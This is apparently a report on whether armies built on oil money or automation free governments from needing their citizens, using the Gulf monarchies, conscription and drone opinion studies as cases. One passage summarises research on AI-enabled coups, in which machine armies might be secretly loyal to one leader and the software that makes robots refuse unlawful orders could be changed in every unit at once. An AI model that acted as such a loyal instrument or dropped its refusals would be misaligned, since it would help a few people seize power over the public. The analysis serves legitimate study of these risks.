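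A child who starts school in 2026 will finish a master's degree around 2044. By then, AI laboratories may need very few human researchers, while fabs may still compete for people who can repair lithography machines. A government that cared only about chips and AI would therefore have more reason to build technical colleges near its fabs than to send more people to university. It would also have reason to keep those colleges small enough to close if fabs later needed fewer technicians.

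## What do the Gulf monarchies show about buying military power?

The six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) import most of their weapons, and most of the six also hire foreigners as soldiers. None has an automated army, but because their income comes largely from oil and gas, their governments depend unusually little on their citizens' work. They offer some evidence about how well a state can fight with forces it has bought, and about how it treats citizens whom its army hardly needs.

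### Money that citizens did not earn

A rentier state takes its name from rent, the economists' term for income from owning something valuable. A government that owns an oil field can sell the oil for many times what it costs to pump, and the field needs few workers. The government receives the money first and decides how much to pass on. In most countries, workers and companies receive wages and profits first, so the government has to tax that income and has a financial interest in people's productivity.

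None of the six Gulf monarchies taxes its citizens' salaries, although Oman plans to start with high earners in 2028. They differ in how much they rely on oil. Kuwait's government gets around nine-tenths of its revenue from it, while Dubai, one of the UAE's seven emirates, relies mainly on trade, property and tourism.

Oil revenue is also less stable than taxes on wages. The oil price fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2015, and wages almost never fall that sharply. *The Effect of Crude Oil Price Changes on Civil Conflict Intensity* argues that such price changes affect how intensely oil-dependent states fight civil wars by changing what they can spend on their armed forces.

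### Who serves in the Gulf armies

No Gulf government publishes the number of foreigners in its forces, but Barany (2020) gives estimates in *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf*, which draws on more than 150 interviews in the region. Most of the foreigners are Sunni Muslims from Arab countries and South Asia. They mainly serve in the lowest ranks, and citizens hold nearly all the officers' posts. The table combines Barany's estimates with arms import figures from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, in George, Djokic and colleagues (2026), *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*.

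| State | Estimated share of foreigners | Where many come from | Share of world arms imports, 2021–25 | Part supplied by the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Comparatively small | Pakistan, Yemen | 6.8% | 77% |
| Qatar | Up to 85%, leaving out officers and conscripts | Pakistan, Sudan, Colombia | 6.4% | 48% |
| Kuwait | 25–50% of the regular forces, or about 80% of the rank and file | Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh | 2.8% | 62% |
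| UAE | At least 70% of enlisted men | Oman, Yemen | 2.7% | 42% |
| Bahrain | Almost all of the rank and file, according to an exiled sociologist | Pakistan | 1.0% | 99% |
| Oman | The smallest in the region | – | 0.5% or less | – |

These estimates are rough. The two figures for Kuwait differ partly because one covers the whole regular force and the other only the lower ranks, and the lower one also counts stateless people who have lived in Kuwait for generations. The estimates for the UAE in the 1990s contradict each other. Barany reports that Omanis alone made up at least 60% of military personnel, while Ardemagni (2018), in *Building New Gulf States Through Conscription*, puts all foreigners together at about 40%.

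Foreigners often do the kinds of military work that citizens avoid in civilian life. Kuwait has a Bangladeshi brigade for supply and maintenance, and in Yemen Bangladeshis put up the Emirati forces' tents and carried their water. Other foreigners bring skills. Jordanians often serve as sergeants, and the UAE has paid Colombians with experience of guerrilla war several times what they earned at home. In Oman, which is poorer, citizens do almost every job in the forces and consider military service prestigious and fairly well paid.

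Barany argues that hired soldiers also suit the rulers politically, because they seldom join coups and have few ties to the people they may have to control. During the 2011 uprising, Bahrain mainly used Pakistani personnel against protesters. A government can dismiss foreign soldiers without losing support, and their deaths cause little anger at home. A ruler could want robots for the same reasons. But hired soldiers sometimes disobey, and in 2013 Bahrain deported 180 Pakistanis for breaches of discipline. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia admit only citizens to their National Guards, which suggests that these rulers do not want to depend entirely on foreigners.

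### Imported weapons and American protection

Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, the UAE and Bahrain have fewer than 25 million citizens between them, but they received almost a fifth of the world's imports of major weapons in 2021–25. That is more than the two largest importers, Ukraine and India, received together.

The Gulf monarchies were buying protection as well as weapons. Ifri's *The Gulf Monarchies' Armed Forces at the Crossroads* says that their own fighting power traditionally mattered little, because they relied for security on foreign relationships, which arms sales helped to sustain. According to the German broadcaster DW, Gulf governments had considered hosting American bases and buying American weapons the best way to deter an attack. Kuwait benefited from its relationship with the United States in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of the country.

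*Third-party interest, resource value, and the likelihood of conflict* (Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin, 2025) presents a model in which the risk of war first rises with the value of a country's oil and then falls. A moderately valuable oil field tempts a neighbour to seize it. If the field is valuable enough, a powerful outsider will want to defend its owner, and the neighbour, expecting this, stays away. In this model the owner may be safe without a good army of its own, so the long survival of the Gulf monarchies is weak evidence that they can fight.

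Protectors also send people. In 2026 Pakistan sent Saudi Arabia about 8,000 troops, around sixteen fighter jets, drones and an air defence system, according to Arab News' *Pakistan deploys jet squadron, thousands of troops to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Pakistanis operate the equipment at Saudi Arabia's expense. One official who had read the two countries' defence pact said it allows for up to 80,000 troops. Britain sent an air defence battery with its own crew, according to The National's *Pakistani jets to Typhoons* (2026). But other countries can refuse to send troops, as Pakistan's parliament did in 2015 when Saudi Arabia asked for help fighting in Yemen.

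### The war in Yemen

In 2015, Saudi Arabia and its allies intervened in Yemen's civil war against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that had seized the capital. According to *Why Energy-Dependent States Lose Wars* (Plithides, 2025), Saudi Arabia mobilized 150,000 troops and 170 strike aircraft and expected to win within weeks. The Houthis had about 30,000 fighters and no air force, and they still rule the north. By SIPRI's figures, which probably miss some smuggled arms, Saudi Arabia imported roughly 250 times the volume of major weapons that Iran sent to the Houthis even in 2021–25.

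The Saudi air force had trouble finding its targets and killed many civilians. Chatham House's *Should the Gulf Arab states join the war against Iran?* (2026) points out that even the best NATO air forces struggle to hit moving targets hidden among civilians and in mountains. The UAE's pilots were more accurate. They had better intelligence, and NATO-certified Emirati controllers guided them from the ground. Saudi Arabia had no such controllers. A small group of well-trained people therefore seems to have made expensive aircraft much more useful.

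On 4 September 2015 a Houthi missile killed 67 coalition soldiers, including 52 Emiratis, according to AGSI's *Soldiers and the Nation*. Ardemagni gives 45 Emirati deaths. The attack was the UAE's heaviest military loss. The country has only about a million citizens, so 52 deaths would be proportionate to about 17,000 in the United States. After the attack, the UAE stopped sending conscripts to Yemen.

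The war flared up again in the summer of 2026. By September the Houthis had hit Riyadh with a missile, seized Yemen's Red Sea coast and begun blockading Saudi oil exports, according to Al-Monitor's *Despite military might, Saudi struggles to crush the Houthis* (2026). The experts it cites blame rugged terrain, Iranian support and Saudi Arabia's reliance on ineffective local allies. In November those allies had to withdraw from large areas, and Saudi Arabia replaced its commander (Azhari and Ghobari, 2026, *After Yemen setback, Saudi Arabia replaces military commander*). Western officials say Saudi Arabia expects to fight well into 2027 (Azhari and Pamuk, 2026, *Saudis preparing for Yemen campaign to last well into 2027*). Saudi Arabia can fund a war for years but has not found people who can win it on the ground.

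### Why oil money buys weak armies

Richer countries usually suffer fewer casualties for each one they inflict, but this doesn't seem to hold when the wealth comes from oil and gas. Plithides studied more than 200 battles fought between 1970 and 2020. About half involved at least one state that depended on oil or gas income, and these states consistently suffered more casualties than their opponents, even when they were richer and spent more on each soldier's equipment and training.

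Plithides blames an economic process called Dutch disease. When a country exports a lot of oil, foreign buyers need its currency, so the currency becomes more expensive. The government also spends the oil money at home, which pushes up wages. Local factories then have higher costs, and their goods become more expensive for foreigners, so many factories close. The army loses a supply of mechanics, technicians and engineers, as well as companies that can make spare parts.

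Plithides estimates that the decline of manufacturing accounts for at least 70% of the link between energy income and poor results in battle. In the 1990s Saudi Arabia bought 315 Abrams tanks and put 200 in storage because it lacked trained crews. When Libya fought Egypt in 1977, it had 1,200 modern tanks but only 600 trained tank soldiers, enough to crew 150 to 200 tanks with three or four people in each.

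Bad government could cause both weak industry and weak armies, in which case the 70% would be too high. The Gulf armies have problems that more factories would not fix. In *The Political Economy of Gulf Defense Establishments*, Barany describes rulers who award important posts for loyalty and family connections, and buy weapons partly for prestige. Nobody outside the ruling families can check their spending. In CSIS's *Military Officers in the Gulf*, Barany writes that graduates of the region's military academies are almost certain to become colonels, and that princes who want to fly fighter jets usually get to. He rates the Gulf armies "at best mediocre" and attributes this partly to schools that reward memorization.

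The report considers the UAE a partial exception. It built a competent force despite being an oil-rich monarchy, so neither oil nor absolute rule makes this impossible. It trained its pilots intensively, and many of its citizen soldiers come from the poorer northern emirates, where a military career is attractive. Its advantage came partly from its personnel, but it needed few of them.

### Under attack from Iran

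On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states. By the ceasefire of 8 April the UAE had shot down 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles, according to official figures in Fainberg and Fadlon, *The UAE’s First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*. They put the interception rate above 95% for both drones and ballistic missiles, but warn that wartime censorship makes this hard to verify. Breaking Defense noticed that the UAE also published less detail after the first ten days. The UAE's figures for 8 March, 1,342 drones intercepted out of 1,422, give a drone interception rate of 94%.

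Even if the true rate was somewhat lower, this was far better than the coalition's performance in Yemen. The UAE had bought its defences from the United States, South Korea, Israel and Russia and added its own system. Air defence suits a rich country with few citizens, because radars and computers do much of the tracking and aiming, and the crews protect places they know in advance. Controlling a mountain valley takes many more people, and machines can do less of the work. If robots could do this work, the Gulf monarchies might gain more than countries that already have good infantry.

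Ammunition was a bigger problem. In 2019 the UAE ordered 452 Patriot interceptors, fewer than the ballistic missiles it had to stop in those forty days, although it also had interceptors from other orders. Rose's *Air and Missile Defense in the Gulf* puts the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at $25,000 to $40,000, while an interceptor can cost millions. At that price, all 2,256 drones would have cost Iran at most about $90 million. In March the United States approved an $8.46 billion emergency arms package for the UAE.

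Approval did not guarantee delivery. Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia and UAE inch closer to US-Israeli war on Iran* reported that the United States could not replace the interceptors the Gulf states had used, and that Iran was attacking the American bases meant to protect those states. By August the war had drained Patriot stocks in both the Gulf and the United States, according to Al-Monitor's *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026). A state that buys its weapons abroad may run out when its supplier needs them too.

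The Gulf states were also short of specialists. Kemal reports in *Gulf states turn to private foreign military specialists amid Iran attacks* that the states looked for foreign radar operators, maintenance crews, electronic warfare experts and pilots, because training their own would have taken too long. Kemal's sources are anonymous, and some are in the business of supplying such specialists. Ukraine's president said 228 Ukrainian counter-drone specialists were working in Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine deploys 228 counter-drone specialists to Gulf states amid Iran war* (2026).

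Crew mistakes can be very expensive. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15s early in the war, and CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* attributes the loss of one pilot's jet to Kuwaiti forces. But American crews make such mistakes too. Slayton's (2026) *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* reports that an American pilot had to eject from an F-16 on 4 December after another American aircraft wrongly targeted it.

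The UAE is now trying to make more of its own weapons. Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026) describes workers assembling drones and missiles for EDGE, which Abu Dhabi owns. Domestic production could make the UAE less dependent on American deliveries, although a factory that imports its parts remains vulnerable to the same shortages.

### Why rich states introduced conscription

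Qatar introduced conscription in 2013 and the UAE in 2014, and Kuwait brought it back in 2017. All three kept hiring foreign soldiers. Arab Reform Initiative's *(Re)introducing Conscription in the Gulf* argues that the main purpose was to build national loyalty, since these countries have too few citizens for a large army. The governments also hoped that service would teach discipline and prepare young men for jobs. Oil prices were falling, and rulers who could no longer keep increasing benefits wanted to give citizens other reasons to feel attached to the country.

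Kuwait's first intake supports this view. About 6,500 men were the right age, but the army took only 140. More than 2,200 had academic exemptions, and parliament had excused men who worked for private companies so that conscription would not interrupt their careers. These exemptions suggest that the government did not badly need soldiers.

These states also had military reasons for conscription. It gave them reserves, and the UAE sent some conscripts to Yemen. Qatar extended service from a few months to a year in 2018, after Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain boycotted it. But the Gulf laws show that a state may still conscript people after it has found others to fight, much as Paglayan argues that states built schools to make children obedient. Military service may therefore continue in a short, mostly educational form even when a state no longer needs the soldiers.

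### Who gets the benefits

Gulf citizens receive free schooling and health care, cheap fuel and electricity, help with housing and, in many cases, comfortable government jobs. The monarchies need few citizens in their armies and do not depend on taxing citizens' wages, so military need cannot explain much of this generosity.

Migrants do most of the work in the richest of these states, and many of the enlisted men are foreign too. Only about 10% of the UAE's 11 million residents are citizens, according to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *UAE Air Defense Network Stands Against Iranian Fire* (2026), and Ardemagni gives 12% for Qatar. Most migrants have no claim to citizens' benefits, and they usually lose the right to stay some time after their jobs end. These governments therefore give the most to the people they need least as workers and soldiers. Benefits depend on citizenship, which migrants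 can rarely earn through work or military service, though Barany says that in rare cases foreign soldiers become citizens after ten to fifteen years of distinguished service.

Gulf rulers may spend money on citizens to buy their loyalty. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits, although its military need for citizens had not suddenly grown. Buying loyalty would also explain why migrants get less, because a government can deport a migrant who protests.

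Kinship explains less, because most people who receive benefits are not royal relatives. Barany counts 3,000 to 5,000 members of Bahrain's ruling family, at most 0.72% of its citizens. Tribal ties include more people, but they seem to matter more for good jobs than for basic services. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, for example, largely exclude Shia citizens from their armed forces but still provide them with schools and hospitals.

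Generous benefits cost a state much less when it has few citizens. Benefits worth $10,000 a year for each citizen would cost the UAE about $11 billion. Saudi Arabia has nearly 20 million citizens, so the same benefits would cost it almost $200 billion, about as much as the government earned from oil in 2024. In the United States they would cost around $3.4 trillion.

Plentiful revenue and a small population are not enough to make rulers spend on their citizens. Equatorial Guinea has fewer than two million people and has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1990s, but its ruling family kept much of the money and most people still have poor schools and clinics. The best of these explanations for the Gulf monarchies' spending therefore seems to be that rulers are buying loyalty, as long as they believe they need it. Gulf citizens can organize through families, tribes and mosques, so ignoring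 them is risky. Rulers with better surveillance and an automated police force might worry less about that risk.

The Gulf states are better evidence of how rulers treat citizens they do not need than of how military competition affects welfare. For decades, American protection let them spend generously on both weapons and benefits, whereas a great power competing with another would have no such protector.

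### Would AI money work like oil money?

Drago and Laine expect a state that lives on AI profits to neglect its people as some oil states do. The comparison may be misleading about military power, because oil tends to shrink manufacturing while AI and robots could enlarge it. Large exports of AI services would raise the value of a country's currency, as oil exports do. But if the currency rose by 20% while robots cut factories' costs by 30%, the factories' goods would still be 16% cheaper abroad. If Plithides is right about manufacturing, a state living on AI profits could avoid most of the military weakness of oil states, and its army would have less reason to hire foreigners.

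But automated factories would not train many mechanics or engineers, and Plithides thinks these skilled people are part of what manufacturing gives an army. As long as weapons need human crews and repairers, a state with excellent robot factories could, like Saudi Arabia, have too many tanks for its trained soldiers. Once machines did that work too, the state could be as independent of its citizens as an oil state and also have the military strength that oil states lack. Its people would then have less protection than Gulf citizens do.

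Governments would also find it harder to collect AI profits than oil profits. A state usually owns its oil, and an oil field cannot move abroad. Private companies own most leading AI systems and could move some of their profits or data centres abroad if taxes rose. A government might then depend on a few companies for revenue, as it once depended on millions of taxpayers.

The United States and European countries would start from a very different position than the Gulf monarchies, because their citizens already vote and have legal rights to pensions. Norway was a democracy with a growing welfare state when it found oil in 1969. It could have stopped relying on its taxpayers, but it still taxes wages heavily and saves much of the oil money in a public fund. Norway shows that institutions can survive a large outside income, though it also had American protection through NATO and only about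 four million people at the time.

The United States is still far from being a rentier state. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half. Personal income and payroll taxes still bring in about four-fifths of federal revenue, although some of that is tax on investment income.

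Wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls. If the economy grew by 4% in a year and labour's share dropped by one percentage point, total pay would still rise by about 2%. At that pace, the share would take about 25 years to halve, and the government would then have more wages to tax than it does today. It would still gain from healthy, skilled workers, even if AI companies paid a growing part of the military budget.

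## Would governments still need their citizens' consent to fight?

A government that can pay for an army without taxing its people may still need their consent to use it. Recruits have to enlist or accept the draft, and soldiers have to obey orders. The public has to keep obeying the law, and in a democracy, voters have to tolerate the deaths and the cost. People can withdraw one kind of consent while still giving another. Most Americans drafted for Vietnam reported for duty even as support for the war fell sharply.

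### Why people agree to serve

Self-interest does not easily explain why anyone accepts the draft. A victory benefits people who stayed at home as much as those who fought, and nobody's share of it is worth dying for. The political scientist Margaret Levi examined this puzzle in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), using more than two hundred years of military service policy in six democracies. She concluded that people are more likely to comply if they think the government makes and carries out its decisions fairly and believe other citizens are doing their share.

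Levi's cases include Canada's conscription crises. In 1917 the government introduced conscription after promising not to, and more than nine in ten of the first men it called up applied for exemption. In 1942 another government asked voters to release it from a promise not to send conscripts overseas. Nearly two-thirds of voters nationwide agreed, but over 70% in mostly French-speaking Quebec refused, and the government sent no conscripts to Europe until the last months of the war. Refusal made conscription slower and politically damaging, though it did not keep Canada out of either war.

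Kings could no longer rely on mercenaries once they needed larger armies, according to a summary of Levi's work from the Skytte Prize, a political science award she won. Automation could reverse this by making armies small enough to hire again, and more people may want to serve if the job is flying drones from a bunker.

However, a government with a partly automated army might find conscription harder to justify. When the state takes nearly every fit young man, each of them can see that the others are serving too. If a lottery takes one in twenty, each conscript sees most of his peers stay at home. On Levi's account, the government would then depend heavily on people trusting the lottery. Most citizens' willingness to serve would stop mattering only when volunteers could fill every post.

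### Voters, deaths and taxes

Voters have limited democratic governments mainly by turning against wars that kill many of their soldiers. John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell sharply after the first losses and then more slowly, as Walsh and Schulzke (2018) explain in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. Other researchers think casualties matter less. American support for the intervention in Somalia, for instance, was falling before the 1993 battle that killed eighteen soldiers and supposedly turned the public against the intervention.

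Jonathan Caverley, a political scientist, argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that voters may be too willing to fight once machines spare them the danger. In most democracies, the voter in the middle of the income range earns less than the average, because a few very rich people pull the average up. That voter therefore pays less than an equal share of a war's cost.

Suppose five voters must decide whether to fight a war that costs 30 and is worth 5 to each of them. A 10% tax on everyone's income would pay for it.

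| Income | Tax | Value of the war | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 40 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 60 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 150 | 15 | 5 | −10 |

The war costs more than the 25 it is worth to all five voters together, but three of them gain from it and would vote for it. If all five earned 60, each would pay 6 and nobody would want the war. Conscription would also prevent the war if each voter counted the risk of being drafted as a cost of 2, because the middle voter would then lose from the war and oppose it. In this argument, inequality and expensive weapons both make a democracy more willing to arm and fight.

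Caverley summarizes his evidence in his reply to reviews of his book (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*). Across 37 democracies, people with lower incomes were more likely to want higher military spending. In the United States and Israel, they were also more willing to use force. Democracies that faced a threat spent a larger share of their defence budgets on equipment. Democracies with equipment-heavy forces were more likely to use or threaten force to change the status quo, but autocracies with such forces were not. Extremely unequal democracies armed less and were less aggressive than moderately unequal ones, perhaps because their typical voter is too poor to afford even a small tax.

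David Lake mainly objects that the theory does badly outside defence. If typical voters could make the rich pay for the policies voters want, unequal democracies should redistribute far more than they do. Wealthy people can also influence policy through campaign donations and threats to move their money abroad. Another reviewer, Elizabeth Saunders, points out that most voters pay little attention to foreign policy and tend to repeat what their leaders tell them, so the polls may measure how well leaders have persuaded them.

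Caverley replies that even a leader who starts a war on his own initiative has to keep voters from objecting, which gets easier as the war burdens them less. This weaker claim is more convincing, and it is enough to show that automation would loosen a constraint on governments.

Poorer voters would not necessarily give up welfare for weapons. The Monkey Cage's *Income Inequality and Democratic Militarism* (2013) suggests that they might want other public services even more than a strong military, and the rich would pay most of the bill for those too. Caverley's theory also depends on the rich continuing to pay. If Scheve and Stasavage are right that mass conscription produced the highest taxes on wealth, a war without conscripts could shift more of the cost back to the median voter, who would then be more careful about starting it.

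### Do drones make people more willing to attack?

Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a mock news story about American plans to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. They varied only whether the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft, or paratroopers. Their two samples were 1,000 people representative of American adults and 1,202 people recruited online.

In the representative sample, the odds that someone fully supported the attack were 28% lower if it used paratroopers instead of drones. If half of the people who read about drones had given full support, about 42% of those who read about paratroopers would have. The online sample showed a slightly larger difference. Attacks by drones and by crewed aircraft got about the same support, probably because Americans have grown used to losing very few pilots. People expected more American casualties with paratroopers, but not a lower chance of success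 or more civilian deaths, so concern for the soldiers seems to explain the difference. Walsh and Schulzke call the difference modest and doubt that it would often decide whether the country goes to war.

Even this small effect may not come from the weapon itself. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three further experiments in which participants were told that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Support was the same for both. In the original experiment, people may have taken the choice of weapon as a clue about how dangerous the mission was.

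Opinion on autonomous weapons depends heavily on how researchers describe them. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), an American experiment in 2015 found 61% support when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, but 41% when they were used to attack and worked no better. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, found that support depended on whether people thought the machines made more mistakes than weapons under human control. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that most of these experiments use American participants and often involve terrorist targets, which may inflate approval.

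The experiments also measured support for starting a war, and automation may do more to prolong one. If support falls as deaths accumulate, a war in which few soldiers die could last a very long time. The United States fought in Afghanistan for almost twenty years, though General George Marshall had said after the Second World War that a democracy could not fight a seven years' war. *Democratic Militarism* attributes the length of wars like the one in Afghanistan partly to low casualties.

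### When soldiers refuse

In the spring of 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in about half of France's divisions refused to attack. The army punished the leaders but also suspended large offensives and gave the men better food and more leave. Refusal can also stop a seizure of power. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

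Refusing to fight often fails to stop a government. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government replaced him and sent the army in anyway. Refusal works only if enough people refuse at the same time, or if those who refuse are hard to replace.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people trying to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, but that AI could do those people's work instead. They warn that an army of machines could be loyal to one leader, openly or secretly. They want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and several people to share control over military AI.

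Engineers could probably train robots to refuse to fire on protesters. However, anyone able to change the robots' software could remove the refusal from all of them at once, whereas a general has to persuade or replace human soldiers unit by unit. Commanders may also dislike weapons that can refuse orders, because an enemy could learn to trick the weapons into refusing lawful ones.

The companies that supply military AI can refuse too. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reports in *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that by March 2026 the Pentagon had barred the use of Anthropic's model because the company would not allow it to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company's refusal affects a government more quickly than a few soldiers' would, but a government can change suppliers more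 easily than it can replace an army. This check is therefore weak unless the leading companies all refuse the same things.

### Ruling people who do not agree

A government at war also needs to prevent unrest at home, since soldiers who guard a city against its own inhabitants can't fight the enemy. Watching a population used to take many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and at least 170,000 informants, together roughly one for every sixty inhabitants. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 post, argues that AI removes the need for so many people because software can do the watching. By one count it cites, at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance in 2019.

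In the presentation *Democracy and Robots*, Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues more broadly that robots would make it cheaper both to occupy foreign countries and to repress people at home. A government can make, buy or take what it wants, and it takes more when taking is cheap. Over the past century, labour became more valuable and harder to seize, which encouraged democracy and the end of colonial empires. Gartzke expects automation to reverse much of this and perhaps begin a second colonial era.

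He makes an exception for knowledge work. A guard can force someone to dig, but it is much harder to force someone to have a good idea, so a government that needs scientists has to offer them rewards. If AI systems took over most research, as they have begun to do at AI companies, the need for scientists would protect very few people.

### Guns, drones and democracy

Some writers connect popular government with cheap guns. In Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), the economist Noah Smith describes how, around 1400, a poor farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman who had trained all his life as a mounted archer off his horse. Smith does not say that guns produced democracy. He expects drones to end the age of the infantryman in turn, because machines get cheaper while people get more expensive. He predicts that war will need more capital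 and knowledge and that societies will have to reorganize to keep up.

The 2026 post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* repeats that claim as one of several standard explanations. Autocracies found it easier than democracies to supply armoured horsemen. Once ordinary men had guns, knights could no longer reliably put down a revolt, and rulers needed mass armies. The post suggests that obedient robots could reverse this and make it cheap to find and kill dissenters.

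The dates do not fit well with the idea that guns helped bring about democracy. One reader of the post objected that pikes and guns had clearly overtaken mounted knights by about 1500, but most of Europe did not become democratic for another four centuries. Smith himself says that in the 1600s gunpowder favored governments that were good at collecting taxes, many of which were absolute monarchies. Von Knebel doubts that armed citizens frightened rulers into sharing power, which is another reason to question the link. Guns may have helped democracy only after railways and industry made mass armies possible.

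Another reader argued that whether governments need their citizens' consent depends on whether the best soldiers come from a class too large to buy off and skilled enough to organize. Athens depended on citizens who could afford armour and on poorer citizens who rowed its warships, and both groups had the vote. By this standard, drones could help either citizens or their rulers. A skilled pilot with a drone that costs a few hundred dollars is a little like an Athenian rower, and rebels in Myanmar have used such drones against the army since the coup of 2021. But a million autonomous drones would give power to whoever controlled the factories and the software, so replacing the pilots threatens popular government more than the use of drones does.

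### Occupying a hostile country

Defeating an army is often easier than governing the country afterwards. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgents gives 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants as a commonly cited minimum. At that ratio, governing a country of 30 million people would take 600,000, more than most armies have. If robots could do nine-tenths of the work, it would take 60,000 people.

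In the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one participant argued that an occupier's real problem is convincing people that its rule is legitimate, and that robots are no better at this than soldiers. People who are not convinced will not run the modern economy that made the country worth taking. The same applies to a government facing a revolt at home. If this is right, popular governments will keep an advantage in defending their own territory, however weapons change.

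Others replied that an invader might not need the population. If it wanted a copper mine, robots could dig the copper and guard the site. Or it might only want to destroy a rival's missiles and factories and then leave, as Israel arguably did in Iran. The first participant answered that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the occupier was willing to kill or expel the people living nearby.

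How well resistance protects a country therefore depends on what the occupier wants and how brutal it is willing to be. Resistance is a strong defence when a country's wealth comes from its people's work, which an invader cannot carry off, but a weaker one when the wealth comes from natural resources. As automation reduced the value of people's work, more countries would come to resemble those that rely on natural resources, and a brutal occupier would lose less by driving the inhabitants out.

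### What citizens could still withhold

Automated forces need electricity, data links and spare parts, and a few people can interrupt all of these. In early 2022 Belarusian railway workers and hackers disrupted lines that carried Russian troops and supplies towards Ukraine. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts that individual saboteurs will still be able to cause such disruption even if governments learn to ignore mass protests.

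Sabotage gives ordinary people less influence than a strike or a vote. In a country of 50 million, if one person in 100,000 were willing to attack a power line, the government would face 500 saboteurs. Better schools and pensions might reduce that number but would hardly bring it to zero, so the government might prefer to spend the money on guards and surveillance. A strike, by contrast, needs thousands of people, so a government can often end it by giving most of them what they want.

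Citizens also provide militaries with useful information. In 2022 Ukraine set up a phone service for reporting Russian troops, and it received hundreds of thousands of messages. Occupiers struggle to find insurgents if the neighbours won't talk. Sensors are taking over some of this work, and Ukraine now uses thousands of microphones to track incoming drones. But a microphone cannot show an occupier which of two brothers is hiding weapons. People's knowledge of one another may remain militarily useful for longer than their labour.

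Civilians may also decide when a war ends. Gartzke argues that the side whose robots win can declare victory, but the war ends only when the loser accepts defeat. If losing robots does not hurt a country enough to make it accept defeat, both sides have a reason to attack civilians, and a side that strikes only military targets may lose. A government would then depend on its people's willingness to endure bombing, even if none of them fought.

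The Second World War suggests this dependence varies with the kind of government. American investigators found that Allied bombing badly lowered German morale, but most people kept working, partly because a police state gave them little choice. A dictator with automated factories would not even need people to work. A democratic government under bombardment has to worry that voters will choose someone who promises peace, so it has a military reason to pay for shelters, hospitals and reliable power. Finland, for example, has shelter places for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people.

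## Would welfare become a pure cost in military competition?

If machines replaced everything that citizens contribute to military power, spending on citizens would no longer make a state stronger. Whether it would make the state much weaker depends on how fast welfare spending and the economy grow. A simple model can illustrate this, though its numbers are invented and it does not come from any study.

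### Dividing output between people and machines

Suppose a state divides its whole output between people and machines. It spends a share *s* on people, which covers schools, clinics, pensions and anything else that keeps citizens healthy, skilled and willing. It spends the rest on machines, including factories and data centres as well as weapons. Its military power is

*P* = (1 − *s*)^(1 − β) × *s*^β

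Here β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much human capital contributes to power relative to machines. At β = 0.3, spending 10% more on people raises power by about 3%, while spending 10% more on machines raises it by about 7%. At β = 0, power depends only on machines.

The logarithm of power is (1 − β) ln(1 − *s*) + β ln *s*. If the state moves a little money from machines to people, the second term rises by β/*s* per unit moved and the first falls by (1 − β)/(1 − *s*). Power is greatest where the gain equals the loss, so β(1 − *s*) = (1 − β)*s*, which simplifies to *s* = β. If the weight on people, β, is 0.3, the state is strongest when it spends 30% of its output on them.

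The table compares a state that always spends 25% on people with a rival that has the same output but always chooses the share that maximizes power.

| Weight of people (β) | Rival's spending on people | How much weaker the 25% state is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 13% |
| 0 | 0% | 25% |

When β is 0.5, the 25% state is weaker because it spends too little on its people, so military competition rewards building more schools. At 0.3, its spending is close enough to the best level that the difference hardly matters. As β falls further, the state spends too much on its people and its disadvantage grows. At 0.05, the disadvantage is more than half of what it would be if people contributed nothing. Military competition could therefore put generous states at a disadvantage well before machines had completely replaced people.

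The formula assumes that all spending on people is equally useful, which overstates the power of welfare states. If 10 of the 25 points went to pensions and care for the old and added nothing to power, only 15 would count, and at β = 0.3 the state would be about 15% weaker than its rival instead of 0.6%. Rich countries may have carried a burden of roughly this size for decades. If so, a gap of 13% or 15% is not enough by itself to make governments abandon welfare.

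### A fixed share or a fixed standard of living

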